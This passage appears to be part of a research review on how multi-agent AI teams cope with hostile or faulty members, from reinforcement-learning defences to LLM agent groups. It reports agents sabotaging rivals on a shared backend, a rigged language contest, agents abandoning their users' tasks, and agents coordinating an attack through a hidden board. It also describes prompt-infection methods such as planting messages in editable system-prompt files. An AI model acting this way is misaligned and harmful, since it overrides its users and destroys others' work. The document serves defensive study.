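A team that has practised only against the worst case may misjudge a member that wants something else, such as keeping one aisle clear for its owner. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, also published at ICLR, allow for any aim at all. Teammates can't see an adversary's private reward, but they can see how much the team loses. The method, called BATPAL, therefore sorts adversaries by the damage they do to an ordinary, undefended team:

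$$\eta = \frac{V_{\max} - V}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

V_max is the undefended team's score when every member is honest, V is its score with this adversary, and V_min is the lowest score the same member could cause. If an undefended team of honest members makes 95 deliveries an hour, this adversary cuts that to 75, and the worst possible adversary would cut it to 55, the severity η is (95 − 75)/(95 − 55) = 0.5.

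BATPAL divides the scale from 0 to 1 into equal bands, four in the main experiments, and trains one adversary for each band. Each adversary tries to do as much damage as possible to the team being trained, but its damage to the original undefended team must stay within its band. Training an adversary therefore takes two sets of games, one against each team. The defended team trains against adversaries from all the bands, and its belief network estimates both which member is hostile and how severe the attack is.

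Adversaries that do very different amounts of damage must behave differently, so the bands make the team practise against varied attacks. Kazari and Dán also prove that a policy prepared for band k out of K falls short of the best possible response by at most k/K of the range from V_max to V_min. But an undefended team satisfies the same bound because of how the bands are defined, so the evidence that BATPAL works comes from its experiments.

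The researchers compared BATPAL with several other methods, including that of Li and colleagues, against ten attack policies. In a StarCraft battle with five units on the team, the strongest attack that none of these methods had trained against cut the undefended team's win rate from 96% to 0%. Against the same attack, BATPAL won 72% of games, Li and colleagues' method won 35%, and a team trained specifically against it won 75%. BATPAL did worse against a subtler attack that balanced damage against the risk of looking abnormal, winning 52% of games compared with 83% for the specially trained team.

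BATPAL was not always the best method. In an eleven-unit battle, it won 29% of games against an adversary originally trained against Li and colleagues' method, which itself won 51%. BATPAL can also prepare for several hostile members by treating them as one combined agent, although the number of combinations grows quickly. With two hostile units out of ten, it won 32% of games against the strongest attack, and with three it won none.

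Removing the belief network cut the win rate against the unfamiliar attack in the five-unit battle from 72% to 33%. Telling the agents the true severity band and the hostile member's identity gave only 34%. Kazari and Dán attribute this to the band describing how bad an attack is but not what kind it is. A network that infers the band from behaviour may pick up useful detail that the label leaves out.

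### Choosing which failures to practise

An adversary that attacks at every step of training can make a team too cautious, because the agents learn not to rely on any teammate. MARTA, a method by Mguni and colleagues accepted at ICML in 2026, adds a learner called the Switcher, which decides when the team would learn from a failure. At each step, it either leaves the team alone or picks one agent to fail. A second learner, the Adversary, then controls that agent and makes it act either randomly or as harmfully as possible.

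The Switcher's reward rises as the team's reward falls, but it takes a penalty c for every step of failure. It therefore triggers a failure only where it expects the team to lose more than c. If c is 5 deliveries, for example, it would not trigger a breakdown on an open floor that makes the team lose 1 delivery, but it would trigger one at a junction that makes the team lose 12. Setting c close to zero brings back the constant attacks, and a larger c limits practice to the worst failures. An owner who doesn't know what c should be can instead limit the number of failures. In a traffic simulation, the Switcher learned to cause most of its failures at intersections and at entry and exit points.

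Mguni and colleagues added MARTA to existing training methods and tested it with agents that malfunctioned:

| Task | Base method | Score without MARTA | Score with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic junction | QMIX | −54.2 | −48.2 |
| Foraging | QMIX | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Pursuit | QMIX | 395 | 480 |
| StarCraft, 3 units | VDN | 2.57 | 5.57 |
| StarCraft, 8 units | VDN | 5.08 | 5.58 |

VDN is a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the agents' separate value estimates. The paper's main reported gain, 116.7%, comes from the StarCraft task with three units. It is weakly supported because there were only three training runs, and the standard deviation of the score without MARTA was 3.14, larger than the score itself. The pursuit result is more convincing because the gap is several times the spread.

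MARTA did about as well as Li and colleagues' method when the same agent was at risk of failing throughout, and better when any agent could fail at any step. Li and colleagues' game assumes that types stay fixed for a whole episode. The second test breaks that assumption, so a belief built up over many steps can identify the wrong agent. But Mguni and colleagues designed MARTA for malfunctions such as stuck motors, not for a member that plans its deception. Owners worried mainly about breakdowns have good reason to try it, but the methods based on beliefs are a better starting point against a member that waits to betray the team.

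### What suspicion costs an honest team

Most teams have no hostile member most of the time, so even a small loss in ordinary performance can outweigh the benefit of protection. MARTA's main results were all measured with faults present, so they don't show how it performs without them. Kazari and Dán give the clearest comparison. The table shows their scores with every member honest, then with one member being the strongest of the attackers that none of the methods had trained against. The StarCraft figures are win rates, and the other two are rewards rescaled from 0 to 1.

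| Task | Undefended (MAPPO) | Li and colleagues' method | BATPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 5 agents | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.59 / 0.15 | 1.00 / 0.35 |
| Covering landmarks, 3 agents | 0.99 / 0.53 | 0.97 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.81 |
| StarCraft, 5 units | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.35 | 0.98 / 0.72 |
| StarCraft, 10 units | 1.00 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.89 |

BATPAL does not measurably reduce performance in any of these tasks. In the ten-unit battle, Li and colleagues' method scores 0.02 lower than no defence when every agent is honest and 0.29 higher when one is not, so it raises the average score if a traitor is present in more than about 6% of games. The 0.02 could easily be noise. In foraging, the method does worse than no defence in both cases. Rescaling makes that loss look larger than it is, but the raw reward is still nearly a fifth lower, at about 0.60 (0.59 after rescaling) against 0.73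 for the undefended team. Foraging agents often have to gather around the same food to collect it, so an agent that wrongly distrusts a partner probably loses more there than in a battle, where it can keep shooting.

Li and colleagues reported no such loss in their own foraging test. They used a different map with four agents, and during training they saved versions of the team that had become more robust without losing cooperative reward. Owners would be sensible to copy this practice, but it works only if training produces such a version.

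A team can apparently train against traitors very often without becoming too suspicious. BATPAL gave each combination of hostile member and severity band the same probability as an all-honest team. With five members and four bands there are 21 possibilities, so an all-honest team should have come up in only about 5% of training episodes, yet it still played at full strength. The belief network seems to be important here, as removing it lowered the honest team's score in the landmark task from 1.00 to 0.81. This is presumably because agents that can't distinguish honest teammates from hostile ones have to treat them alike. In the five-unit battle, however, the honest team did only two points worse without it.

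### From small games to real machines

These experiments used teams of 2 to 11 agents in simple simulated worlds, and some of the rules protected the team. Li and colleagues switched off collisions in their foraging task because a hostile agent could otherwise block its teammates and cause a permanent deadlock. In their StarCraft battle, the hostile unit could not shoot its own side. They chose these rules because they wanted to study attacks that work through behaviour alone, but a real robot can block a doorway and a real vehicle can ram another. The scores therefore leave out the harms that a fleet owner would probably worry about first.

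Real teammates are also harder to judge. In Kazari and Dán's experiments, all honest agents shared one policy network, so an honest teammate acted much as the observer would have acted in its place. Vehicles from different makers, or robots with worn wheels and different software versions, behave much less alike. A belief network trained on identical teammates may misclassify these ordinary differences as hostility. It would also need observations of its teammates' actions, which are difficult to get in traffic or behind shelving.

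The mathematics does little to close this gap. Mguni and colleagues prove that their training process converges when the agents' value estimates are tables or linear functions, but they acknowledge that the guarantee does not extend directly to deep networks. Li and colleagues name robot swarms, traffic lights and power grids as future applications.

The procedure applies to real fleets better than the win rates do. A fleet owner with a reasonable simulator can freeze the team's policies, train each member in turn to attack the rest with collisions switched on, and compare a defended team with an undefended one. The simulated honest robots should vary as much as the real ones, or the test will understate false alarms. The owner could then replay the worst attacks on a closed floor at low speed, with a person driving the hostile robot. If the real team loses far more than the simulated one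 did, the simulator is missing something that the attack exploits, and more training in it is unlikely to help until someone finds the gap.

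## Groups of language-model agents with a malicious member

The hostile robots and game units described so far did harm mainly through how they moved. Language-model agents mostly cooperate by writing to one another, so a hostile member can do harm through what it writes. It might hand over a stock-counting program with a subtle mistake, which the other agents would build on while still trying to do their own jobs. It might also tell them to drop the program and do something else. Any that obeyed would then be working for the attacker, and might pass the order on.

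### One member that makes plausible mistakes

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured how much one bad member reduces a group's performance. They ran six existing systems of two to five agents on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were writing short Python programs (164 problems), answering arithmetic questions with a hidden trap (50), translating ambiguous sentences (100), and judging which of two chatbot answers was better (80). Scores on every task range from 0 to 100.

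The researchers made one agent faulty in one of two ways. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite the agent's role description so that the agent does its usual job but adds errors the others are unlikely to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts its messages before the others receive them, by default altering 20% of the lines in every message. AutoInject controls the error rate more precisely. When the researchers instead asked a GPT-3.5 agent to put errors in 20% of its lines, it did so in 1.6% on average. The honest agents did not know that a member was faulty.

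The six systems are arranged in three ways. In a linear system, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat one, all the agents talk to each other as equals. In a hierarchical one, an agent oversees others that discuss the work among themselves. Averaged over both models and both kinds of error, linear systems lost 23.7 points, flat ones 10.5 and hierarchical ones 5.5. Programming lost the most, at 22.6 points, followed by arithmetic (9.9), judging answers (5.4) and translation (4.7). This order makes sense because one wrong comparison makes a program fail its test, while a translation with one wrong word can still score well.

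A single faulty member made groups score lower than one honest agent working alone. With GPT-4o, honest groups averaged 65.8 points and a single honest agent averaged 60.5. Groups with a faulty member averaged 50.3 with AutoTransform and 57.2 with AutoInject. The pattern was the same with GPT-3.5.

Using a better model did not make the groups safer. In linear systems, AutoTransform lowered scores by 17 points with GPT-3.5 and by 37 with GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is better at following the instruction to sabotage, whereas GPT-3.5 saboteurs tended to stop following it once other agents asked them to fix their mistakes. In flat and hierarchical systems, the loss was about the same with either model, perhaps because honest agents using GPT-4o were also better at catching errors.

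Using programming tasks and GPT-3.5, the researchers also varied how many of the faulty agent's messages contained errors and how many lines were wrong in each. The six systems averaged 64.7 points without errors. Corrupting a fifth of the lines in a fifth of the messages cut this to 60.6, and corrupting a fifth of the lines in every message cut it to 39.2. Adding more errors to each bad message had less effect. With a fifth of the messages corrupted, raising the share of bad lines from 40% to 60% made no difference, because the errors became obvious and the other agents asked for corrections.

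Semantic errors, where code runs but does the wrong thing (such as a loop that starts at the wrong number), generally did more damage than syntax errors. Self-collaboration, a linear system that checks its code with a compiler, lost less than one point to syntax errors and 35 to semantic errors. A false comment in the code that the bug was already fixed could mislead all six systems. A malicious agent therefore does the most damage by making small, plausible mistakes in nearly everything it writes.

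### Whether a hierarchy helps

The ranking of the three arrangements is less certain than the averages suggest. Only two systems represent each arrangement, and every system has its own roles, prompts and number of agents. Self-collaboration and another system, SPP, ran only on programming, so the linear and flat results for the other three tasks rest on one system each. The programming scores with GPT-3.5 and AutoInject, where all six can be compared, are:

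| System | Arrangement | Faulty member | Score without errors | Score with errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | Code engineer | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | Coder | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| Camel | Flat | Assistant | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | Programmer | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | One of two debaters | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |
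| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | Solver | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |

AgentVerse, a hierarchical system, lost the same number of points as MetaGPT, a linear one. Most of the hierarchical advantage here comes from MAD, in which two debaters argue and a judge decides. Only one debater was faulty, so the judge also heard from an honest one. In MetaGPT, a single agent writes the code, so there is no second version to compare it with. Huang and colleagues also attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer. If that is right, the benefit comes from having a second agent write an answer, as in majority voting, and an owner could add one to a linear system without adding a higher-level agent.

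The researchers made a better-controlled comparison by building two new groups of four agents, one with a leader and three workers and one in which every agent talked to every other. On arithmetic, the group with a leader fell from 36 points to 30 and 28 under the two kinds of error, and the group without one fell from 28 to 20 and 16. Each of the 50 questions is worth two points, so the group with a leader answered three and four fewer questions correctly, and the other group four and six fewer. That difference is too small to show whether having a leader helps. Hierarchical systems also lost the least with two other models, Llama 3.1 70B and o1-mini, but the systems still differed in their roles and prompts, so these results don't isolate the effect of hierarchy.

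A hierarchy can also do badly if the hostile member is near the top. In the main experiments, the faulty agent in the hierarchical systems was always a subordinate. In a further arithmetic test, AgentVerse scored 16 when AutoTransform had made only the solver faulty, 14 when the solver and critic were faulty, and 2 when the solver and planner were faulty. The planner sets the direction for the other agents. With AutoInject, the difference was much smaller, 14 against 12. Before relying on a hierarchy, an owner should find out how easily an attacker could reach the agent that gives the orders.

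### Errors that improved the result

In some cases a group did better with errors than without them. The largest gain was 12.1%, when MAD with GPT-3.5 judged answers. One explanation is that an obvious error makes another agent ask for a rewrite, and the rewrite also fixes older mistakes. In an example from Camel, a program already contained a bug when AutoInject added another below it. The second agent noticed only the new bug, but the first agent corrected both when it rewrote the code.

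The other explanation applies to debates, where agents that run on the same model tend to repeat the same arguments and a strange message can stop the repetition. Both explanations depend on an error that stands out. This fits the results, since AutoTransform is designed to produce errors that go unnoticed and improved the score in only one case.

The Camel example also suggests that the agents could fix more mistakes than they normally did. They could have corrected the original bug earlier, but nothing had prompted them to look at that part of the program again.

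### Challenger and Inspector

Huang and colleagues tried two defenses that add more checking. The Challenger adds an instruction to every agent's role description to question the work it receives. Most agents in these systems only carry out their assigned part, even though they run on the same model as the agent that produced the work and could probably spot some of its mistakes. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message between the others and corrects any errors before passing it on.

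The researchers tested both on the programming task with two of the more vulnerable systems, Self-collaboration and Camel. The results for Self-collaboration were:

| Repair | All agents honest | One agent faulty (AutoTransform) | Messages corrupted (AutoInject) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

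The paper's headline claim of recovering "up to 96.4%" comes from the AutoTransform column. It is the share of lost performance that the two repairs together restored:

$$\frac{75.0 - 43.3}{76.2 - 43.3} = 96.4\%$$

This figure is the share of lost points recovered, not the share of errors as the abstract describes it, and it covers one system, one task and one way of introducing errors. The corresponding figure for AutoInject is 93%. These are still very good results, and using both repairs did not lower the score of an honest group. The main drawback is that the Inspector requires at least one extra model call for every message.

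However, nobody redesigned the saboteur to get past the repairs, and retraining attackers against the Go defences broke most of them. A hostile agent that knows about the Inspector could look for mistakes that the Inspector tends to miss. The Inspector is also an attractive target, because an attacker that controls it can rewrite every message between the agents.

False statements can also build up when agents repeat one another, even without an instruction to do so. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, had six agents answer 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, with each agent reading its neighbours' latest answers. He estimated a reproduction number, roughly how many new copies each false claim produces, of 1.08. Combining outside fact-checking, less trust in unreliable agents and isolation of the worst ones lowered it to 0.81 and cut the share of false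 claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. This preprint is mainly about honest mistakes, so the defence may work less well against an agent that lies.

### How an instruction passes from agent to agent

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "cascading infection" for malicious instructions that spread through agents' messages and handoffs. It credits Lee and Tiwari with the name "prompt infection" for the self-replicating kind, in which each agent that accepts the instruction also passes it on.

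A malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent only if every step of the infection succeeds. The instruction must reach an agent, for example in an email or a message from a hostile member. That agent must accept it as something it should do and send it to another agent, which must accept it in turn. Many agents start each session with an empty context (the text the model can currently read), so for them the instruction must also survive in a file that they will read when their next session starts.

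Let p be the chance that an infected agent infects the next one it meets, and c the number of agents it meets before somebody cleans it. Each infected agent then produces on average

$$R = p \times c$$

new infections. The infection grows when R is above 1, which means that c has to be larger than 1/p. If p is 0.5, an infected agent needs to meet more than two others. If the owner can get p down to 0.05, it needs to meet more than 20, which may be more agents than the group contains.

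Curing infected agents also helps. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) models agents that chat in pairs, where infection keeps growing if an honest agent's chance of catching it from an infected partner is more than twice an infected agent's chance of returning to normal. The paper criticises defences that spread one shared "cure" to all agents, because the cure pulls them towards a new common behaviour instead of restoring their original one. Automated detectors such as *INFA-Guard* (2026) look for infected agents as well as the original attacker, since removing only the attacker may not stop the infection.

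### Vaccination by planted memories

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) studied infection in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents: a manager, a robot technician and five specialists. After the agents began work on an ordinary research problem, the researchers sent one specialist a malicious instruction intended to make the group blow up the laboratory. They didn't send it to the manager because of its authority, or to the technician because it would probably have obeyed at once without spreading the instruction.

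The experiment tested each defence in 180 runs, using 12 versions of the instruction three times each on five OpenAI models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Without a defence, the laboratory exploded in 42 of the 180 runs. Agents usually passed the instruction on in their own words instead of copying it. In one run, a specialist passed the order to the manager, the manager told the technician to prepare the robot, and the technician ran the dangerous procedure. Because every agent could run code, however, the number of explosions does not measure spread alone.

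Two of the four defences were safety instructions added to every agent's prompt. The passive version told agents to watch out for suspicious requests, and the active version also told them to warn the others. The other two, which the researchers call vaccines, placed a false memory of receiving a malicious request at the start of an agent's history. In the passive vaccine the agent refuses the request, and in the active one it also alerts the others. The remembered requests have nothing to do with explosions; in one, somebody asks the agent to send the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address.

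To test whether the defences made agents less cooperative, the researchers sent harmless but unusual requests to agents from earlier runs and counted how many the agents accepted.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
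| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Active vaccines did best, but they prevented only four more explosions in 180 runs than active instructions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in cooperation is much clearer. Safety instructions made agents refuse many harmless requests. One version of GPT-4o accepted only 17% of such requests, down from 92%. The vaccines did not measurably reduce cooperation. The whole reduction in Peigné and colleagues' data comes from the instructions, although they write that defences tend to reduce cooperation. Perhaps an agent learns more about what to refuse from an example of one bad request than from a general order to be suspicious.

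The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-4o mini blew up the laboratory in half of its undefended runs. The passive vaccine did not help it, but the active one raised its success rate to 86%. GPT-3.5 Turbo appeared to do worse with safety instructions than without them, although each per-model figure is based on only 36 runs.

Accepting odd requests is also only a rough measure of cooperation, as the researchers acknowledge. A group could accept every request and still do poor work, or become more careful without taking longer to finish. It would be more useful to measure how much of the laboratory's ordinary research gets done with each defence in place. The attacks were also simple, and the researchers did not rewrite them to get past the vaccines.

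### Hijacked coordination among honest agents

A group can behave as if it had a malicious member even when nobody has corrupted any of its agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) studied groups in which one agent reads webpages or files, another runs code, and an orchestrator usually decides which agent acts next. The orchestrator relies on the agents' reports about how their tasks went. If an agent reads a malicious page and repeats part of it in its report, the orchestrator may treat the attacker's words as a trusted agent's account of what needs to happen next.

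Computer security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. The attack succeeds once the orchestrator sends the wrong task to an agent that can do damage. Unlike infection, it doesn't require any agent to adopt a new goal or pass anything on to a second victim.

Triedman and colleagues tested the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. A malicious webpage got them to run harmful code in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged across models, and in every attempt for some combinations of model and orchestrator. Known prompt injections aimed at single agents almost never did. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. Another agent then wrote some, adding a comment not to run it, and a third agent ran it.

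Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes the general problem that a group of agents can be unsafe even when each member is safe. Each agent in the AutoGen run did something that might have been harmless alone, but together they did what the first agent had refused to do. Tests showing that each agent resists attack on its own would not have revealed this.

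The success rates are for software and models available in early 2025, so they are a poor guide to how often the attack works today. The reliance on other agents' reports is harder to remove, because an orchestrator also needs those reports to detect real errors and recover from them.

### Tests on models of 2026

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on newer models in *Mind Viruses*, a study from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it makes an agent spread it to others. To find effective ones, they had a language model write several candidates, tested how well each spread, kept the best and asked for variations, repeating this for about ten generations.

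One experiment used a team of six coding agents, including one infected with an idea that could only send messages. An agent counted as infected if its own notes clearly promoted the idea by the end. Even harmless ideas could take over. In one run, a message about whales led most of a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents to spend time planning a whale conservation project instead of working on their programming task. The team's owner gets less work from the agents in such a case, even though none of them did anything dangerous.

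Harmful ideas generally spread less well, and how well they spread depended heavily on the model. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Spread also fell sharply when the infected agent could write to only one other agent, which then had to infect the rest of the team.

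The researchers also tested longer chains. An infected agent exchanged messages with a fresh one, and then both lost their context, so only what was saved in the new agent's files could spread to the next agent. The researchers tried to spread actions as well as ideas, including leaving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, deleting a user's files and running an unknown install script. They found messages that spread all of their chosen actions on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 had resisted the supremacy ideology in the coding team, so resistance to one kind of content does not reliably predict resistance to another.

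The message spread much more often when an agent stored it in a file that was loaded into its system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads first. This file described the agent's personality and goals, and the agent could edit it. Agents that stored the message there infected the next agent 55% of the time, so each would have to meet about two others for the infection to keep growing. Agents that stored it in an ordinary file infected the next agent only 17% of the time, so each would have to meet about six. When they failed, it was usually because they did not try to spread the message. Owners could therefore slow this kind of infection considerably by preventing agents from editing their standing instructions.

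Agents without a task became infected more easily than agents with one. Having a task protected a group mainly because infected agents worked on their project files instead of passing the message on.

Ideas also changed as agents retold them in the chains, mostly becoming weaker. A message about the moral status of AI became a vague agreement to treat other agents kindly, and one about American dominance became a note about the type of computer the agents ran on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of malicious instructions that adapt as they spread, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. In the chains, however, messages that kept their content over ten meetings often did so because agents copied them exactly, which should make them easier for a filter to recognise.

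### A short warning and its limits

Papadopoulos and colleagues then added a paragraph to the agents' standing instructions, warning that some agents carry self-spreading ideas and telling each agent to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. This almost completely stopped actions from spreading. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to delete the message from their files, so the warning raises the recovery rate as well as lowering the infection rate.

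The researchers also reran their search on Haiku 4.5 with the warning in place. After 15 generations and more than 150 candidate messages, none had spread beyond the first agent it reached. This is better evidence that the warning works than most failed searches would be, because the same method had found messages that worked on Haiku 4.5 without the warning. But it covers only one model and one search method. For the file-deleting action, the ordinary search had failed even against unwarned agents, and the researchers succeeded only after they let the coding tool Claude Code read the transcripts and revise the message. A natural next test would be to run that stronger search against agents given the warning.

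Anderson summarises the study as finding that the risk is currently easy to mitigate. This is fair for instructions that openly tell agents to pass them on, and Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat real but limited. They had less success spreading messages through a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message. They also searched 1.4 million posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found about 2,000 that seemed to be attempts to start an infection. In nearly every case, a few accounts had written most of the related posts, and the other accounts stopped posting them when those few did.

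The warning may still make the agents less cooperative. Peigné and colleagues' safety instructions also looked effective until the researchers measured how many harmless requests the agents refused. Ordinary delegation often looks like what the warning prohibits, as when a manager asks an agent to switch to a new file format and tell the testers to do the same. The infection rates don't show whether warned agents would refuse such requests, so an owner should test this before relying on the warning. A vaccine might reduce cooperation less, but someone would have to repeat the vaccine experiment on current models.

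Some attacks spread without any request that a warned agent could recognise. Anderson cites work by Weckbecker and colleagues in which one agent shifts another's preferences through subliminal associations in ordinary text, which would be much harder to filter. Papadopoulos and colleagues achieved moderate spread on their simulated social network with an install script that directly overwrote the agent's standing instructions. An agent that runs such a script doesn't have to be persuaded to pass anything on, and the script also erases any warning in the file it overwrites.

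Agents may also copy one another without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face through a hidden message board. According to Anderson, some of them cited others' participation as a reason to continue. It is unclear how much this influence mattered, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and used models with weaker refusals, and the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. But if peer influence played a part, a warning against messages that ask to be passed on would not have stopped it, because no such message was needed.

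## Agents that compete for the same machines and resources

AI agents that need the same computer, network or radio channel can stop one another from working, even if they never exchange a message. They don't need malicious instructions to do this, since each may only be trying to finish its own job. The clearest demonstration is an experiment that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in August 2026.

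### Three agents and one backend

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one Claude model each had to migrate the same backend, the server side of a web service, from Python to another language. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* gives the target languages as Go, Rust and TypeScript. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but the backend was on a fourth machine that all three could change. At the start, no agent knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and watched the agents for four hours.

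The three tasks were incompatible, so an agent's first sign of a rival was probably that its work had disappeared. All the models quickly treated this as deliberate interference. They protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals' by disabling accounts, running programs that repeatedly stopped the rivals' processes, and disguising their own programs as another agent's. Each countermeasure gave the other agents better evidence that they were under attack.

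Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed to a resolution. Runs in the fourth group never settled. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved for each model. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. About 118 of the 120 Mythos 5 runs (98%) ended in a truce.

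That figure describes only how the runs ended, and agents took hostile action earlier in some of them. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out and later reversed this. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. Anyone who depends on the backend would also want to know how long it was unusable and how much work the agents destroyed before the conflict ended.

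To reach a truce, the agents had to recognise that their rivals had conflicting instructions. They then often apologised in written notes, removed their hostile programs and asked for a human to step in. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest application. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. In the case Anthropic describes, the other two agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

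### Hostile conduct without a hostile owner

The operators in this experiment intended no harm and gave the three agents ordinary programming tasks, so an owner who searched the instructions for malice would have found none. Each agent was still an adversary in the sense used here, because it lowered the others' performance as a means to its own goal.

The written reasoning also shows that some agents had considered the harm. A Mythos Preview agent described removing its rivals' access as "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", then weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the service unusable. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5, a document on the model's tests and risks, that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model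 registers these actions as transgressive while taking them. Testing whether a model can say that sabotage is wrong is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will sabotage others.

The owners could end this conflict, like other clashes of instructions, by agreeing on a single language. But an operator may not be able to identify the cause from the server's logs, so they have to restore access and separate the agents first, and can look into motives afterwards.

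### How often ordinary agents would meet such a conflict

Anthropic gave the agents contradictory goals on purpose, and at least some of them had administrator rights on the shared machine. A security executive quoted by TechRadar, Seemant Sehgal, calls conflict a foreseeable outcome of giving autonomous systems competing objectives and the means to act. This is a fair criticism of anyone who was surprised, but the experiment still measures something useful, which is what agents do once they are in conflict. It doesn't measure how often they get into one:

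$$\text{hostile episodes} = \text{jobs} \times \text{share that collide} \times \text{share of collisions that turn hostile}$$

The experiment concerns only the last factor. If a company's agents do 10,000 jobs a week and one job in 5,000 leads to a collision, the company would see two collisions a week. If most collisions turned hostile, as they did in the test, the company would have a regular problem even though contradictory instructions were very rare.

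There is some evidence that agents also come into conflict when nobody has arranged it. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real deployments inspired the experiment. It has also reportedly seen an unplanned conflict, in which a fault started several Mythos 5 agents in the same working directory while they were solving mathematics problems. The agents shared files and a limit on requests, and many of them stopped other agents and tried to avoid being stopped themselves. This was a single incident in faulty software, but the agents' tasks did not conflict with one another.

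Agents with the same goal can also undo one another's work. In an engineering post, Anthropic describes parallel Claude agents that made good progress while each had a different failing test to fix. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

Something similar happened when Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together in 12 hours. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the problem mostly by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 often had agents editing the same files and still got most of its changes accepted. Anthropic didn't report any sabotage in these runs, so a shared workspace alone doesn't seem to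 make agents hostile. It may matter more whether one agent's success means another's failure.

The experiment did not test groups that mixed different models. Its three agents were always copies of one model, so an agent inclined to escalate always faced two others with the same inclination. A Mythos 5 agent facing two Opus 4.6 agents might reach a truce less than 98% of the time, since all three agents must agree to one.

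### Flooding a shared queue

Agents can stop one another from working without interfering with anyone's files or accounts. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a place in the queue up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

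To see why this happens, suppose the system picks at random among the requests it receives. If agent i sends r_i requests a second, its share of the accepted jobs is

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

When a system assigns jobs in proportion to requests, ten agents that each ask once a second get 10% of the jobs each. If one of them starts asking 30 times a second, its share rises to 77% and each of the others drops to 2.6%. The others can recover their share only by asking as often. Once all ten ask 30 times a second, each is back at 10%, but the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of 10. An agent that returned to one request a second would get less than 0.4% of the jobs, so no agent has a reason to slow down alone.

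If rejecting a request takes up some of the bandwidth, the flood also reduces the total amount of work done. The 117 accepted jobs alone don't show how large the reduction is. A run in which agents took turns on a fixed schedule would show how many jobs the system could have accepted without the flood.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules for sharing, but adds that its success depends on the agents' instructions and their inclination to cooperate. If agents agree to send one request per second, an agent that breaks the agreement gains the most, so the resource's owner would also need a quota that the system enforces. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same moment, so a bad choice that one agent makes can be repeated by many at once and overload the resource.

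### Exhausting language-model agents on purpose

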